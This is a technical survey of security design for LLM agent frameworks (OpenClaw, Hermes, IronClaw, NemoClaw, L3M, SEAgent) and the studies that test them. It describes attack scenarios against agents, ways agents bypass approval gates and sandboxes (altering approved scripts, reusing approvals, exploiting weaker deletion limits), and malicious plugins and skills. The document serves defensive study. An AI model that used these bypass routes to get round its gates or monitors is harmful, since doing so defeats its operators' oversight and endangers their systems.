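Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to free some disk space, and the model proposes a shell command that deletes old log files. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* gives the order of the checks that plugins can take part in:

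1. OpenClaw runs the trusted policies that come with it. These are checks for rules that the host itself relies on, such as a spending budget or limits on the agent's workspace.
2. It runs trusted policies from installed plugins, in the order the plugins loaded. The user must have explicitly enabled each of these plugins, and the plugin must declare its policies in advance. OpenClaw refuses to register an undeclared one.
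3. It runs ordinary hooks, starting with the highest priority.
4. If a hook has requested approval and none has blocked the call, OpenClaw pauses and asks the user.

Suppose both kinds of trusted policy let the command through, and four ordinary hooks then examine it. The first changes the command so that it moves the files to another folder instead of deleting them. The second requests the user's approval, which freezes the parameters so that the user decides on the same command that OpenClaw would run. The third tries to add another folder to the command, but the parameters are already frozen. The fourth blocks the call. The block is final, so the command doesn't run, and OpenClaw skips any hooks with a lower priority.

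If nothing had blocked the call, the user would have had a limited time to respond, and OpenClaw would have treated silence as a refusal. When several hooks request approval, only the first request counts. The plugin writes the question the user sees, but OpenClaw adds the plugin's identifier, so a plugin can't use this interface to request approval under another plugin's name.

### Which rules only restrict

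A hook can block a tool call by returning "block: true". If it returns "block: false", OpenClaw treats this as no decision and moves on to the next hook. A hook therefore cannot tell OpenClaw to allow a call that another hook would block. This rule is restrict-only, unlike the rule for Inspect's approvers.

Requests for approval can also only restrict a call, because they add a condition it must meet. OpenClaw's other limits still apply after the hooks have finished, including its sandbox, its approvals for shell commands and its restriction of some tools to the owner. A hook can't override any of these limits or give the model a tool that OpenClaw has withheld.

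A hook that changes a call's parameters may make the call do something the original did not. Each hook receives a copy of the original call, without other hooks' changes, and OpenClaw uses the last change unless a hook has requested approval. A hook may therefore allow a call after checking parameters that differ from the ones OpenClaw finally uses. A developer who needs certainty can have the hook request approval, which locks the parameters.

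Plugins can also add environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts) to the agent's shell commands. OpenClaw discards variables that could change which program or library a command uses. It has to filter what plugins add through this hook because combining the plugins' answers would not prevent harm.

All these rules determine what OpenClaw does with the value a hook returns, so they constrain a plugin only when it acts through the hook. A plugin can delete a file without a tool call by calling the operating system directly with the Gateway's rights, and then no policy or hook runs. The plugin also shares a process with the code that combines the hooks' decisions.

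The rules work better against the model, which can act only through OpenClaw. They also stop benign plugins from accidentally cancelling one another's refusals.

Even for the model's actions, the hooks don't cover everything equally. OpenClaw can hand work to other agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which have their own tools. A hook can block calls to Codex's tools but can't change their parameters. The maintainers also warn that when Codex or GitHub Copilot is doing the work, developers shouldn't rely on the hook that inspects a request before the model receives it.

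### When a check fails or never loads

OpenClaw blocks a tool call if a hook checking it crashes or takes longer than 15 seconds, the default limit. OpenClaw's *Hook reference* describes the same behavior for hooks that check a new agent run or an installation. Most other hooks fail open. For example, if a hook meant to remove confidential data from outgoing messages crashes, OpenClaw logs the error and skips the hook. The maintainers therefore advise developers to enforce policies with the hooks that fail closed.

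A hook can fail closed only if OpenClaw has registered it. When a plugin can't load, OpenClaw removes whatever the plugin had registered and continues with the plugins that work. This is sensible for a plugin that adds a voice or a messaging service. But if the plugin contained a safety check, the agent runs without that check, and the user has to look at the plugin diagnostics to find out.

Some developers supply safety checks as plugins. cdot65's *Hook Lifecycle (v2.1.0)* describes a plugin that sends the agent's prompts, answers and tool calls to a scanning service called AIRS. The plugin can block a tool call or replace an answer, but when it finds a problem in a user's message, it adds a warning to the model's instructions, which works only if the model follows it. The plugin has settings for failing open or closed, and users can turn off each guard in its configuration. Like a security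 driver in the Windows kernel, it has no more privileges than the extensions loaded beside it.

### Hermes Agent's hooks

Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from the AI company Nous Research, also runs some hooks in its central process, the gateway. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* describes a folder for these gateway hooks. At start-up, Hermes loads every properly formed hook in the folder and runs it with the same access as the gateway, including any credentials the gateway has loaded. Hermes doesn't sandbox the hooks or ask the user to confirm new ones. The settings that enable and disable plugins don't apply to these hooks, and Hermes loads them even in safe mode.

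Nous Research calls this "trusted by placement", meaning that putting a hook in the folder counts as consent. It argues that anyone who can write to the user's Hermes folder could already run code by changing other settings there. A confirmation prompt would therefore do little against an attacker with that access, but it might still help someone who copies a hook from a website without reading it.

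Hermes checks tool calls through a separate system of plugin hooks. As in OpenClaw, any hook that blocks a call overrides one that approves it, and a hook can also change the call's arguments. If a hook exceeds its time limit, which is 30 seconds by default, Hermes blocks the call. But if a hook crashes, Hermes logs the error and moves on to the next hook, so the call can go ahead without that check. OpenClaw blocks the call whether a hook times out or crashes.

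A developer can cause such a crash by misnaming a field, which makes the hook fail on every call. Hermes reports the first failure as a warning, then records identical failures only in its more detailed debugging log. This keeps the ordinary log readable, but a user who misses the first warning may believe the check is working.

### The maintainers' position on plugins

OpenClaw's maintainers don't claim to protect users from plugins that users have installed. *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to the project's security policy, makes plugins part of the trusted computing base. Installing a plugin gives it the same trust as any other program on the machine, so the maintainers expect that it may read files and run commands. They ask anyone reporting a security flaw to show that something bypassed a boundary, for example that a plugin loaded without authorisation. GitLab's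 *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a March advisory, treats a function that lets plugins run commands the same way.

Li, Li and Li (2026) explain in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that each extension makes it harder to know what the agent is authorised to do. The paper proposes design principles and reports no experiments.

The maintainers' position is at least consistent with the design. The history of Java's Security Manager suggests that a promise to contain hostile plugins in the Gateway would be hard to keep. But the maintainers' position means that most of the protection has to come before a plugin loads.

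OpenClaw has had flaws at that point too. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026), a public vulnerability record, reports that versions before 2026.3.12 automatically loaded plugins from a folder in the user's current workspace without checking whether the user trusted them. Starting OpenClaw in a project downloaded from someone else could therefore run that person's code. This resembles the flaws in Claude Code's handling of project settings, but a plugin also gained the Gateway's full authority. Another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* (2026), concerned the plugin installer. Since version 2026.2.1, OpenClaw has checked a plugin's identifier and confined the installation to the extensions folder.

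OpenClaw's maintainers trust the model less than they trust plugins. In May 2026, they fixed a check on the agent's changes to OpenClaw's saved configuration so that it rejected any change that was not explicitly permitted. Only the owner could reach the tool that made these changes, but OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal". The current tool can read the configuration but no longer write to it. An agent has to request most lasting changes through a separate tool, which needs a person's approval unless the user has granted full access.

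### Installing plugins and skills

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code when a user installs or updates a plugin. OpenClaw warns before installing from a new, arbitrary source, such as a web repository or a local archive. Automated installations from such a source require an option confirming that the user has reviewed and trusts it.

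Operators can add their own installation policy. After OpenClaw downloads a plugin or skill, it runs a command the operator has chosen, which returns "allow", "warn" or "block". A warning stops the installation until someone explicitly accepts it, while a block stops it with no option to accept. The option that confirms a source doesn't skip this policy. The command can examine the code before any of it runs in the Gateway, whereas a hook inside the Gateway can't do this for a plugin that has already loaded. But an operator has to write or obtain the command and keep it up to date.

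OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to treat skills as trusted code too, and to restrict who can change them. The model carries out a skill's instructions by calling tools, so OpenClaw's tool-call checks can still examine the resulting actions. But a skill can do a lot of harm if the agent is allowed to run shell commands.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found over 300 malicious skills on marketplaces such as ClawHub, OpenClaw's main source of skills. This figure counts published skills, so it doesn't show how many people installed them. OpenClaw classes ClawHub as a trusted source and doesn't show its usual warning about unfamiliar sources for skills from there, but it has a separate warning for suspicious ClawHub releases. The operator's installation policy also applies to ClawHub skills.

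### Four agents compared

Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw and three similar agents with operating systems. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, tools are system calls, and the program running the agent is the kernel. A kernel runs with more privilege than the programs it controls, but all four agents controlled file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. Anyone who took over that code could therefore also reach the file checks.

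The three other agents take different approaches to security:

- IronClaw is a rewrite that makes security a priority. Its core is in Rust, and it runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs inside a confined environment.
- Nanobot keeps its core small, at under 6,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to review.
- NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container. The container restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach and prevents it from changing its own configuration.

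The researchers' criticism about file access applies less to NemoClaw than to the others, because its container, which is outside the agent, enforces some limits on file access. Inside the container, OpenClaw's own checks still run in the same process as the rest of its code.

The researchers looked for nine kinds of protection that are common in operating systems.

| Protection | What they found in the agents |
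|---|---|
| A fixed interface to files and devices | Skills can choose which programs they use to reach files or the network. NemoClaw limits the available paths and hides credentials. |
| Isolation between processes | None of the four isolates tools from one another. Their results all go into the same model context. |
| Sandboxing | IronClaw confines tools that it runs directly, and NemoClaw confines the whole agent. The sandboxes in Nanobot and OpenClaw are off by default. |
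| Separate privileges for each program | IronClaw has four broad permissions for sandboxed tools. Detailed permissions are uncommon. |
| Network filtering | IronClaw has a list of permitted addresses for tools, while NemoClaw filters the agent's connections. |
| Safer programming languages | IronClaw's core is written in Rust. |
| A small trusted core | Nanobot puts most of its functions into tools. |
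| Protected logs | Most agents keep simple log files that skills or tools can overwrite. |
| Separation of data from instructions | Models can't do this reliably. IronClaw includes some methods for detecting hostile instructions. |

To test these protections, Pirch and colleagues devised 16 attack scenarios. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply a skill but had no direct access to the computer. Each agent ran in a virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same state before every test. BPF programs in the kernel recorded what the agent did, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. They used the recommended default settings but turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox, as its developers advise.

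The table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Protection tested | Scenarios | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control over tools | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
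| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, with its sandbox off, failed all five sandboxing tests, while the three agents with sandboxes failed only two of their combined 15. NemoClaw's sandbox around the whole agent protected the computer well, but OpenClaw's users and skills still shared everything inside it, and all five attacks on isolation succeeded.

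IronClaw's total is low partly because it has fewer features, so four of the scenarios could not apply to it. It failed the test of fetching an arbitrary web address, despite its list of permitted addresses. Pirch and colleagues concluded that a protection must cover every route to be effective, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of complete mediation.

These results depend partly on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5-122b-a10b, an open-weight model that complied with most requests. When the researchers repeated the OpenClaw tests with other models, 11 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. They had not adapted the attacks to these models, so more persistent attackers might succeed more often. Against IronClaw, six or seven attacks succeeded whichever model it used. The finding that OpenClaw failed every test therefore applies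 to OpenClaw with a compliant model. With GPT-5.5, many of the attacks failed because the model did not comply, which is useful but doesn't meet Anderson's requirements for enforcement.

OpenClaw's maintainers could also object to the tests in which one user reached another's data, because their security policy assumes a single trusted operator. They advise people who need isolation to turn on the sandbox and restrict the tools. But OpenClaw's documentation shows how to give owners and maintainers in a shared chat different tool access, so some people evidently do share an agent. The researchers tested a version from April 2026, and later releases may behave differently.

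None of the scenarios used a native plugin, and the attackers had less access than a plugin has as soon as it loads. The study is therefore more informative about how OpenClaw handles untrusted messages and skills than about its plugin system.

### An audit of OpenClaw's advisories

Zhang and colleagues studied mistakes in OpenClaw's own code. They point out that a developer using a library such as LangChain decides what privileges the finished program will have, whereas OpenClaw is a complete program that runs with all the rights of the user who starts it. Every part of it has those rights, including the code that loads skills and checks permissions, so no internal boundary contains a fault. For example, a permission check placed after the action it should control can expose the whole computer.

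The researchers collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They recovered usable pre-fix source code for 446 of these, which became their benchmark. Of the 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest category, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which a program fails to check properly whether someone is allowed to do something. A popular project attracts more people looking for flaws, so the number of advisories does not directly measure how insecure OpenClaw is.

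Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark to test Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for likely flaws. The standard rules for these programs mostly target ordinary web applications. They wrote 47 additional rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, aimed at the parts of an agent that build prompts, run tools, load skills, make network requests and check permissions. They based the rules on the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them once on the 217 published later.

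| | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the additional rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

These percentages measure recall, the share of known flaws that a program finds. Each was within four percentage points of the result on the earlier advisories, which suggests that the rules had captured recurring mistakes rather than details of particular cases. But the scoring was lenient. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if the program reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, so a program that reported something in every file would have scored 100 per cent.

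The additional rules were much less accurate on a current version of OpenClaw, where they produced 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample matched the kind of flaw the rule described, a precision of 12 per cent. Fifty findings are too few to give an exact rate, and a match didn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. At that rate, a developer would read about eight findings to reach one worth investigating. All six matches came from narrow rules and none from the broad rules that produced the most findings, so developers could save time by starting with the narrow ones.

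The rules worked best when a flaw had a recognisable form, such as opening a file without checking where its path led. They did worse when the code looked correct and only the policy was wrong, as when a list of forbidden actions omits an entry. Even with the additional rules, Semgrep detected 37.5 per cent of advisories about incomplete lists and CodeQL detected 50 per cent.

The benchmark also contains only flaws that the project disclosed. The maintainers regard a plugin's access to files and commands as expected, so the advisories can't show how much damage installed plugins have done.

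## Two agent designs that keep authority away from extensions

Sandboxes like those of IronClaw and NemoClaw limit the damage an agent can do. Two proposals from September 2026 also separate the ability to request an action from the authority to carry it out, in case an attacker already controls what the agent does. One divides the work among four roles. The other, Amazon's L3M, lets agents write their own extensions and relies on a programming language to stop those extensions from gaining new authority.

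### Four roles between the agent and the system

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) borrows the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate checks each one against a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor runs only approved actions. An auditor regularly reviews a ledger of what happened and reports anything unresolved.

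The agent can send a shell command or a structured request. Shell commands are harder to check because an agent can word the same action in many ways, a problem that also affects Claude Code's permission rules. Structured requests avoid this problem, as do the messages to OpenSSH's monitor. Each request names one operation from a fixed list and gives absolute paths and typed arguments, so the gate can compare it directly with the rules.

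Suppose an agent has written a script that removes old build files and now wants to run it.

1. The planner submits a structured request with the script's path.
2. The gate checks the request against the policy and records a hash of the script's contents.
3. The policy's answer is "ask", so a person has to approve the request on the spot. If nobody responds in time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
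4. The person approves. The approval covers only a file with the recorded hash, and only one run.
5. The executor hashes the script again just before running it and refuses if anything has changed. Otherwise, it runs the script inside an operating-system sandbox and records that the approval has been used.
6. The ledger now holds the decision, the execution, a receipt and a closing entry for the auditor to review.

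Jing added both limits on approvals after tests showed they were needed. The first version checked only the text of the request, so an agent could alter the script after approval. In two of seven tests of this, the altered script deleted a decoy file. Once the executor checked the script's bytes, none of the seven altered scripts ran. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100 per cent.

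Checking the bytes at the last moment also prevents the kind of late change that LangChain's middleware allows.

### The 313-case benchmark

Jing fixed the benchmark before evaluating any version of the system. It has five groups of cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks that the agent should be able to do
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 bypass attacks, which express a dangerous action in a form the gate might not recognise
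- 31 attempts to misuse an approval, for example by changing the file or reusing the approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy or a ledger that the system can't write to

The eight variants, B0 to B7, add protections in stages. The table gives the main results for six of them. The other two, B1 and B3, are intermediate variants that accept only shell commands.

| Variant | Bypass attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
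|---|---:|---:|
| B0: no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| B2: gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| B4: structured requests only | 22.2% | 0% |
| B5: full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| B6: B5 plus a check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| B7: B6 plus the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Most of the attack figures cover 117 cases, because five of the 122 attacks could never have run. B4's figure covers only the 18 attacks that fit its structured format, so it isn't comparable with the others.

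Only the last two steps add a single protection each. Checking the file's bytes raised the share of misused approvals blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent, but had no effect on bypass attacks. Without the sandbox, 36 bypass attacks, almost a third of the total, got past the four roles. Adding the sandbox reduced the number of successful bypass attacks to 9. Jing therefore warns against crediting the architecture with the whole improvement.

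These figures count "ask" as permission, as if the agent had approved its own request. This scores the architecture cautiously, but it complicates comparison with models that had only a written instruction to seek approval. Jing gave that instruction to three models and tested them on 150 of the cases, five times each. Even the most cautious model was scored as permitting 89.8 per cent of bypass attacks, but asking for confirmation, as instructed, also counted as permission, so the result doesn't show how often the models would have acted without asking. The models' inconsistency is clearer evidence against relying on a prompt. Even with randomness set to its minimum, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

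The 11.1 per cent false-denial rate is six of the 54 ordinary tasks. The original count was 11, but Jing found that the evaluation had mistaken five read-only tasks for writes. The gate refused none of the remaining six. Some failed after the gate had approved them because its rules allowed work in places where the sandbox did not, including the temporary folder. Aligning the two sets of limits should reduce the problem. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 22 per cent.

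### Predicted and actual results

The 7.7 per cent attack rate comes from a simulation of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the bypass attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 per cent) took effect.

The two rates are almost identical, but none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed, out of 94, were among the five that did. The predictions still matched the real outcomes in 89.4 per cent of cases, mainly because most attacks failed in both. For the 66 usable cases, the simulation had predicted a success rate of 3.0 per cent. The real runs therefore support a low overall rate but give little reason to trust the simulation's predictions for individual attacks.

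Three of the five successful attacks deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. In a fourth, temporary files the agent had created made the result unreliable. The fifth deleted a decoy outside the workspace without any warning, because the sandbox restricted deletions less strictly than writes. The simulation was based on the assumption that the sandbox restricted both equally.

Jing ran these tests on a copy of the system because testing the original could have destroyed the gate. An early test with the sandbox off reached the original and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

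The benchmark also exposed two defects unrelated to approvals. One was a programming error that made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The system recorded these failures as denials, which made it look stricter than it was. The other defect made the ledger lose 9.66 per cent of its entries when two processes wrote at once and 31.32 per cent when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Design reviews had found none of the four defects.

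### Capability tokens in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a framework in which an agent can turn a repeated task into a new tool. The intended rule is "Capability grows; authority does not." For example, an agent that often looks for unfinished work in a project could write a program that collects every "TODO" comment. After the agent's next start, L3M offers the program as a tool, so the model no longer has to request and read each file.

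L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. Agents write their extensions in Lean too, so the compiler can check how an extension uses authority before the extension runs.

Each agent has a grant, which records what the agent may do. A person writes the first grant. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each kind of authority in the grant. Each token is a program value that includes the limits on that authority. The file token lists the folders the agent may change, and the network token lists the servers it may contact.

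Any function that reaches outside the program needs the matching token as an argument. For example, a tool that fetches a web page passes the network token along with the address. The tool checks the address against the servers listed in the token, and the code that makes the connection checks it again. If the grant doesn't include network access, there is no network token and L3M doesn't offer the tool to the model.

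Only the module that defines a kind of token can create tokens of that kind. L3M's build checks reject any other code that tries to create one or call the operating system directly. Unlike Java's Security Manager, this design fails closed, because code without a token cannot make the call.

### Programs that declare their authority

In Lean, a program's type describes what it accepts and returns. L3M adds a list of the effects the program may have, such as reading files or using the network. A person can read this list to learn what a program can reach without studying the rest of its code. L3M makes three checks before accepting a program:

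1. **The source.** L3M first checks that the file has a restricted form, because Lean can run code while it processes a source file. It then rejects unsafe features and any attempt to create a token.
2. **The type.** The program may use only the effects it lists. If it fetches a web page without listing network access, it doesn't compile.
3. **The tokens.** L3M offers the program as a tool only if the agent's tokens cover everything on the list.

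The TODO program lists only file reading, so L3M can run it without further review. No program can list shell access or calls to the model. An L3M plugin is a bundle of these programs, and L3M rejects the whole bundle if any program fails a check.

Hooks have even less power, because they can't read files or contact anything. A hook receives an event, such as a message from another agent or the end of a task, and proposes a response. It might propose showing the event to the model, ignoring it or forwarding it. L3M checks whether the response is allowed for that event, then carries it out and records it. L3M's design also aims to stop a hook's code from acting directly, which an OpenClaw plugin can do. A faulty hook could still hide a message that the model needed.

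### Grants that only narrow

An agent can create child agents and request a grant for each. L3M refuses any request that exceeds the parent's grant. If G₀ is the first agent's grant, G₁ its child's and so on, the basic rule when each agent is created is

Gₙ ⊆ … ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀.

The simple version of the theorem is false even for the first child, because a child also gets access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues include a counterexample in their proofs, and the theorem they prove adds each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions to the limit.

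An agent's budget, measured in model calls, follows a similar rule. Suppose a parent has a limit of L, lends c₁, c₂, …, cₙ to its children and has r left. L3M guarantees that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + r ≤ L.

Creating more agents therefore can't create more budget, although the proof covers only one batch of loans.

L3M also divides duties between people and agents. An agent may edit a Makefile, which contains instructions for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Unlike Jing's single-use approvals, it remains valid for later runs until any of these files changes.

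Developers can also use separate grants to protect an agent from hostile text. For example, an agent may need to know whether a public bug report describes a particular kind of fault. A program gives the report to a temporary agent with no access to the project or the network, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. A hostile report could still cause a wrong answer, but each answer conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information if timing and failures reveal nothing more.

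### What the proofs cover

The proofs cover individual checks in L3M's code. Eisenach and colleagues do not claim to have proved that a whole session is safe. The table lists their seven main guarantees.

| Guarantee | What is proved | What is assumed | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access stays within bounds | A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | The file-handling code and file system work correctly | The proof covers the path's text; L3M checks links to other locations at run time |
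| Authority narrows | A child's grant can't exceed its parent's when created, and no agent can grant itself authority | Only agents have changed the record of grants | A later grant need not stay within every ancestor's limits, and a person can grant more |
| Tokens match the grant | L3M creates tokens only for authority in the grant | The build checks prevent forged tokens | There is no proof that forgery is impossible |
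| Budgets can't grow | One batch of loans stays within the parent's limit | The parent's account is valid at the start | Later loans and repayments |
| Extensions add no authority | An accepted program directly names only permitted components | Lean's source processing and the code that performs effects are trustworthy | Whether a malicious source file could affect the computer while loading |
| Risky tools get a review | A tool always goes to review if its effects can't be undone and no token limits them | The default review setting is on and tools' effects are classified correctly | Whether the reviewer makes the right decision |
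| File edits can be undone | L3M can restore the bytes that a recorded edit replaced | Git returns the data it stored | Effects outside the computer, and old data that Git has deleted |

The fifth guarantee matters most against hostile extensions, and it has the largest gap. L3M checks the source's form before Lean processes it, but no theorem covers the whole loading process. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the order of the checks and on tests to cover the rest.

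The proofs also can't protect L3M from someone who changes the theorems. The compiler rejects a code change that breaks a theorem but may accept one that weakens the theorem itself. The paper therefore recommends that when agents work on L3M itself, someone other than those agents control the specification.

Even if every check works, an attacker who controls an agent can misuse any permission the agent has been granted. For example, if the agent can read a secret key and publish files, the attacker could make it publish the key.

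### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems that agents solve on the command line. They chose tasks that a public run of Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less. This choice may have favoured Claude Code. Every configuration used the same main model, Claude Opus 5, and had three attempts at each task.

In L3M, a tool is "tame" if the system can undo its effects or a token limits them in advance. Shell commands aren't tame, so by default L3M sends them to a second model for review. If that model objects, the agent can defend the command, change its approach or withdraw the command. If the agent and the second model still disagree, a person decides. The tests used a preset "yes" or "no" in place of the person's decision.

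| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Model calls* | Tokens, millions* | Minutes* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with shell, preset answer "yes" | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with shell, preset answer "no" | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
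| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M with tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

*Average per successful attempt. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two-thirds of what the shell can. That is true for the share of tasks solved at least once, but the number of successful attempts fell by about half, from 34 to 18.

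The benefit from agent-written programs was also small. The difference between 24.3 and 27.0 per cent is one task out of 37, too little to show that the programs helped. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M's instructions to encourage agents to write such programs.

Even when L3M had a shell and no review, it solved fewer tasks than Claude Code and used far more tokens. The paper attributes the extra tokens to L3M's lack of tuning, since the versions with and without a shell used similar amounts. Limits on authority may still explain some of the difference in tasks solved, because Claude Code's shell could reach the network and L3M's ordinary sandboxed shell can't.

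Each reviewed command added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. The reviewer eventually judged about 90 per cent of the commands safe. Agents replaced about 6 per cent with tame tools and withdrew another 2 per cent after an objection. Only 2.4 per cent ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person. Review therefore saved a lot of human attention but required more computing. The evaluation included no attacks, so it doesn't measure how much protection the limits or the reviewer provided.

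### A framework based on labels

In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their framework, SEAgent, labels each tool, agent and database by properties such as its sensitivity and whether its contents are trustworthy. It records how information moves between them and checks that record against rules modelled on SELinux's. One rule stops an agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data.

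SEAgent checks its rules from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the action, although Saltzer and Schroeder advise denying by default. When a rule triggers a prompt, the user can permanently allow that pattern of activity, and the exception takes priority in later decisions. Ji and colleagues describe SEAgent as mandatory access control, but these exceptions let users loosen it, which a restrict-only rule would not permit.

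No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on two benchmarks of hostile instructions hidden in an agent's data. On a benchmark of ordinary tasks, it raised only two false alarms, both on tasks that used three or more tools (5.13 per cent of those tasks). These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The framework assumes that tools come from a trusted source and that an attacker can't interfere with the running program, so the results provide little evidence about malicious plugins.

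### What each design still has to trust

| | Jing's architecture | L3M | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | In the gate and executor, with a sandbox below them | In Lean's compiler when an extension loads, and in L3M's own code at each call | In a monitor between agents and tools |
| Who can change it? | People with access to the gate and policy; the agent has no write access | The person who writes the first grant, and anyone who can change L3M's source | Rule writers, and users who add exceptions |
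| What happens when it is missing or fails? | It failed closed in 87.5% of the fault tests | Without a token there is no call; an unavailable reviewer counts as an objection | An action with no matching rule goes ahead |
| Who would notice? | The auditor, if the ledger is complete | Anyone who reads the agent's log, which the agent can't rewrite | The user, when a rule blocks an action or prompts for a decision |

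The answers for L3M assume that the agent has no unsandboxed shell. A grant can include one, though new grants leave it off. An agent with such a shell could reach its own grant, and the review step would be the only safeguard.

Jing's own code is only 1,635 lines of Python, but its trusted computing base also includes Python, Windows and the sandbox. The sandbox is especially important because it keeps the agent from changing the gate, but its weaker limits on deletion left that protection incomplete. The design also depends on the person who answers approval requests. Jing excluded supply-chain attacks, so the study didn't test a compromised library running inside the gate or executor, as liblzma did inside OpenSSH's monitor.

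L3M's trusted computing base includes Lean's proof checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and a few other programs. It also includes the model provider's interface and the person who writes the first grant. It excludes plugins, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers include them in theirs. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which Eisenach and colleagues consider the closest system to theirs, takes a middle position. Like L3M, it lets an agent's tools grow but not its authority, and it doesn't trust tools that the agent writes. But it trusts modules that the operator has accepted into the framework, so a malicious module could still undermine its checks.
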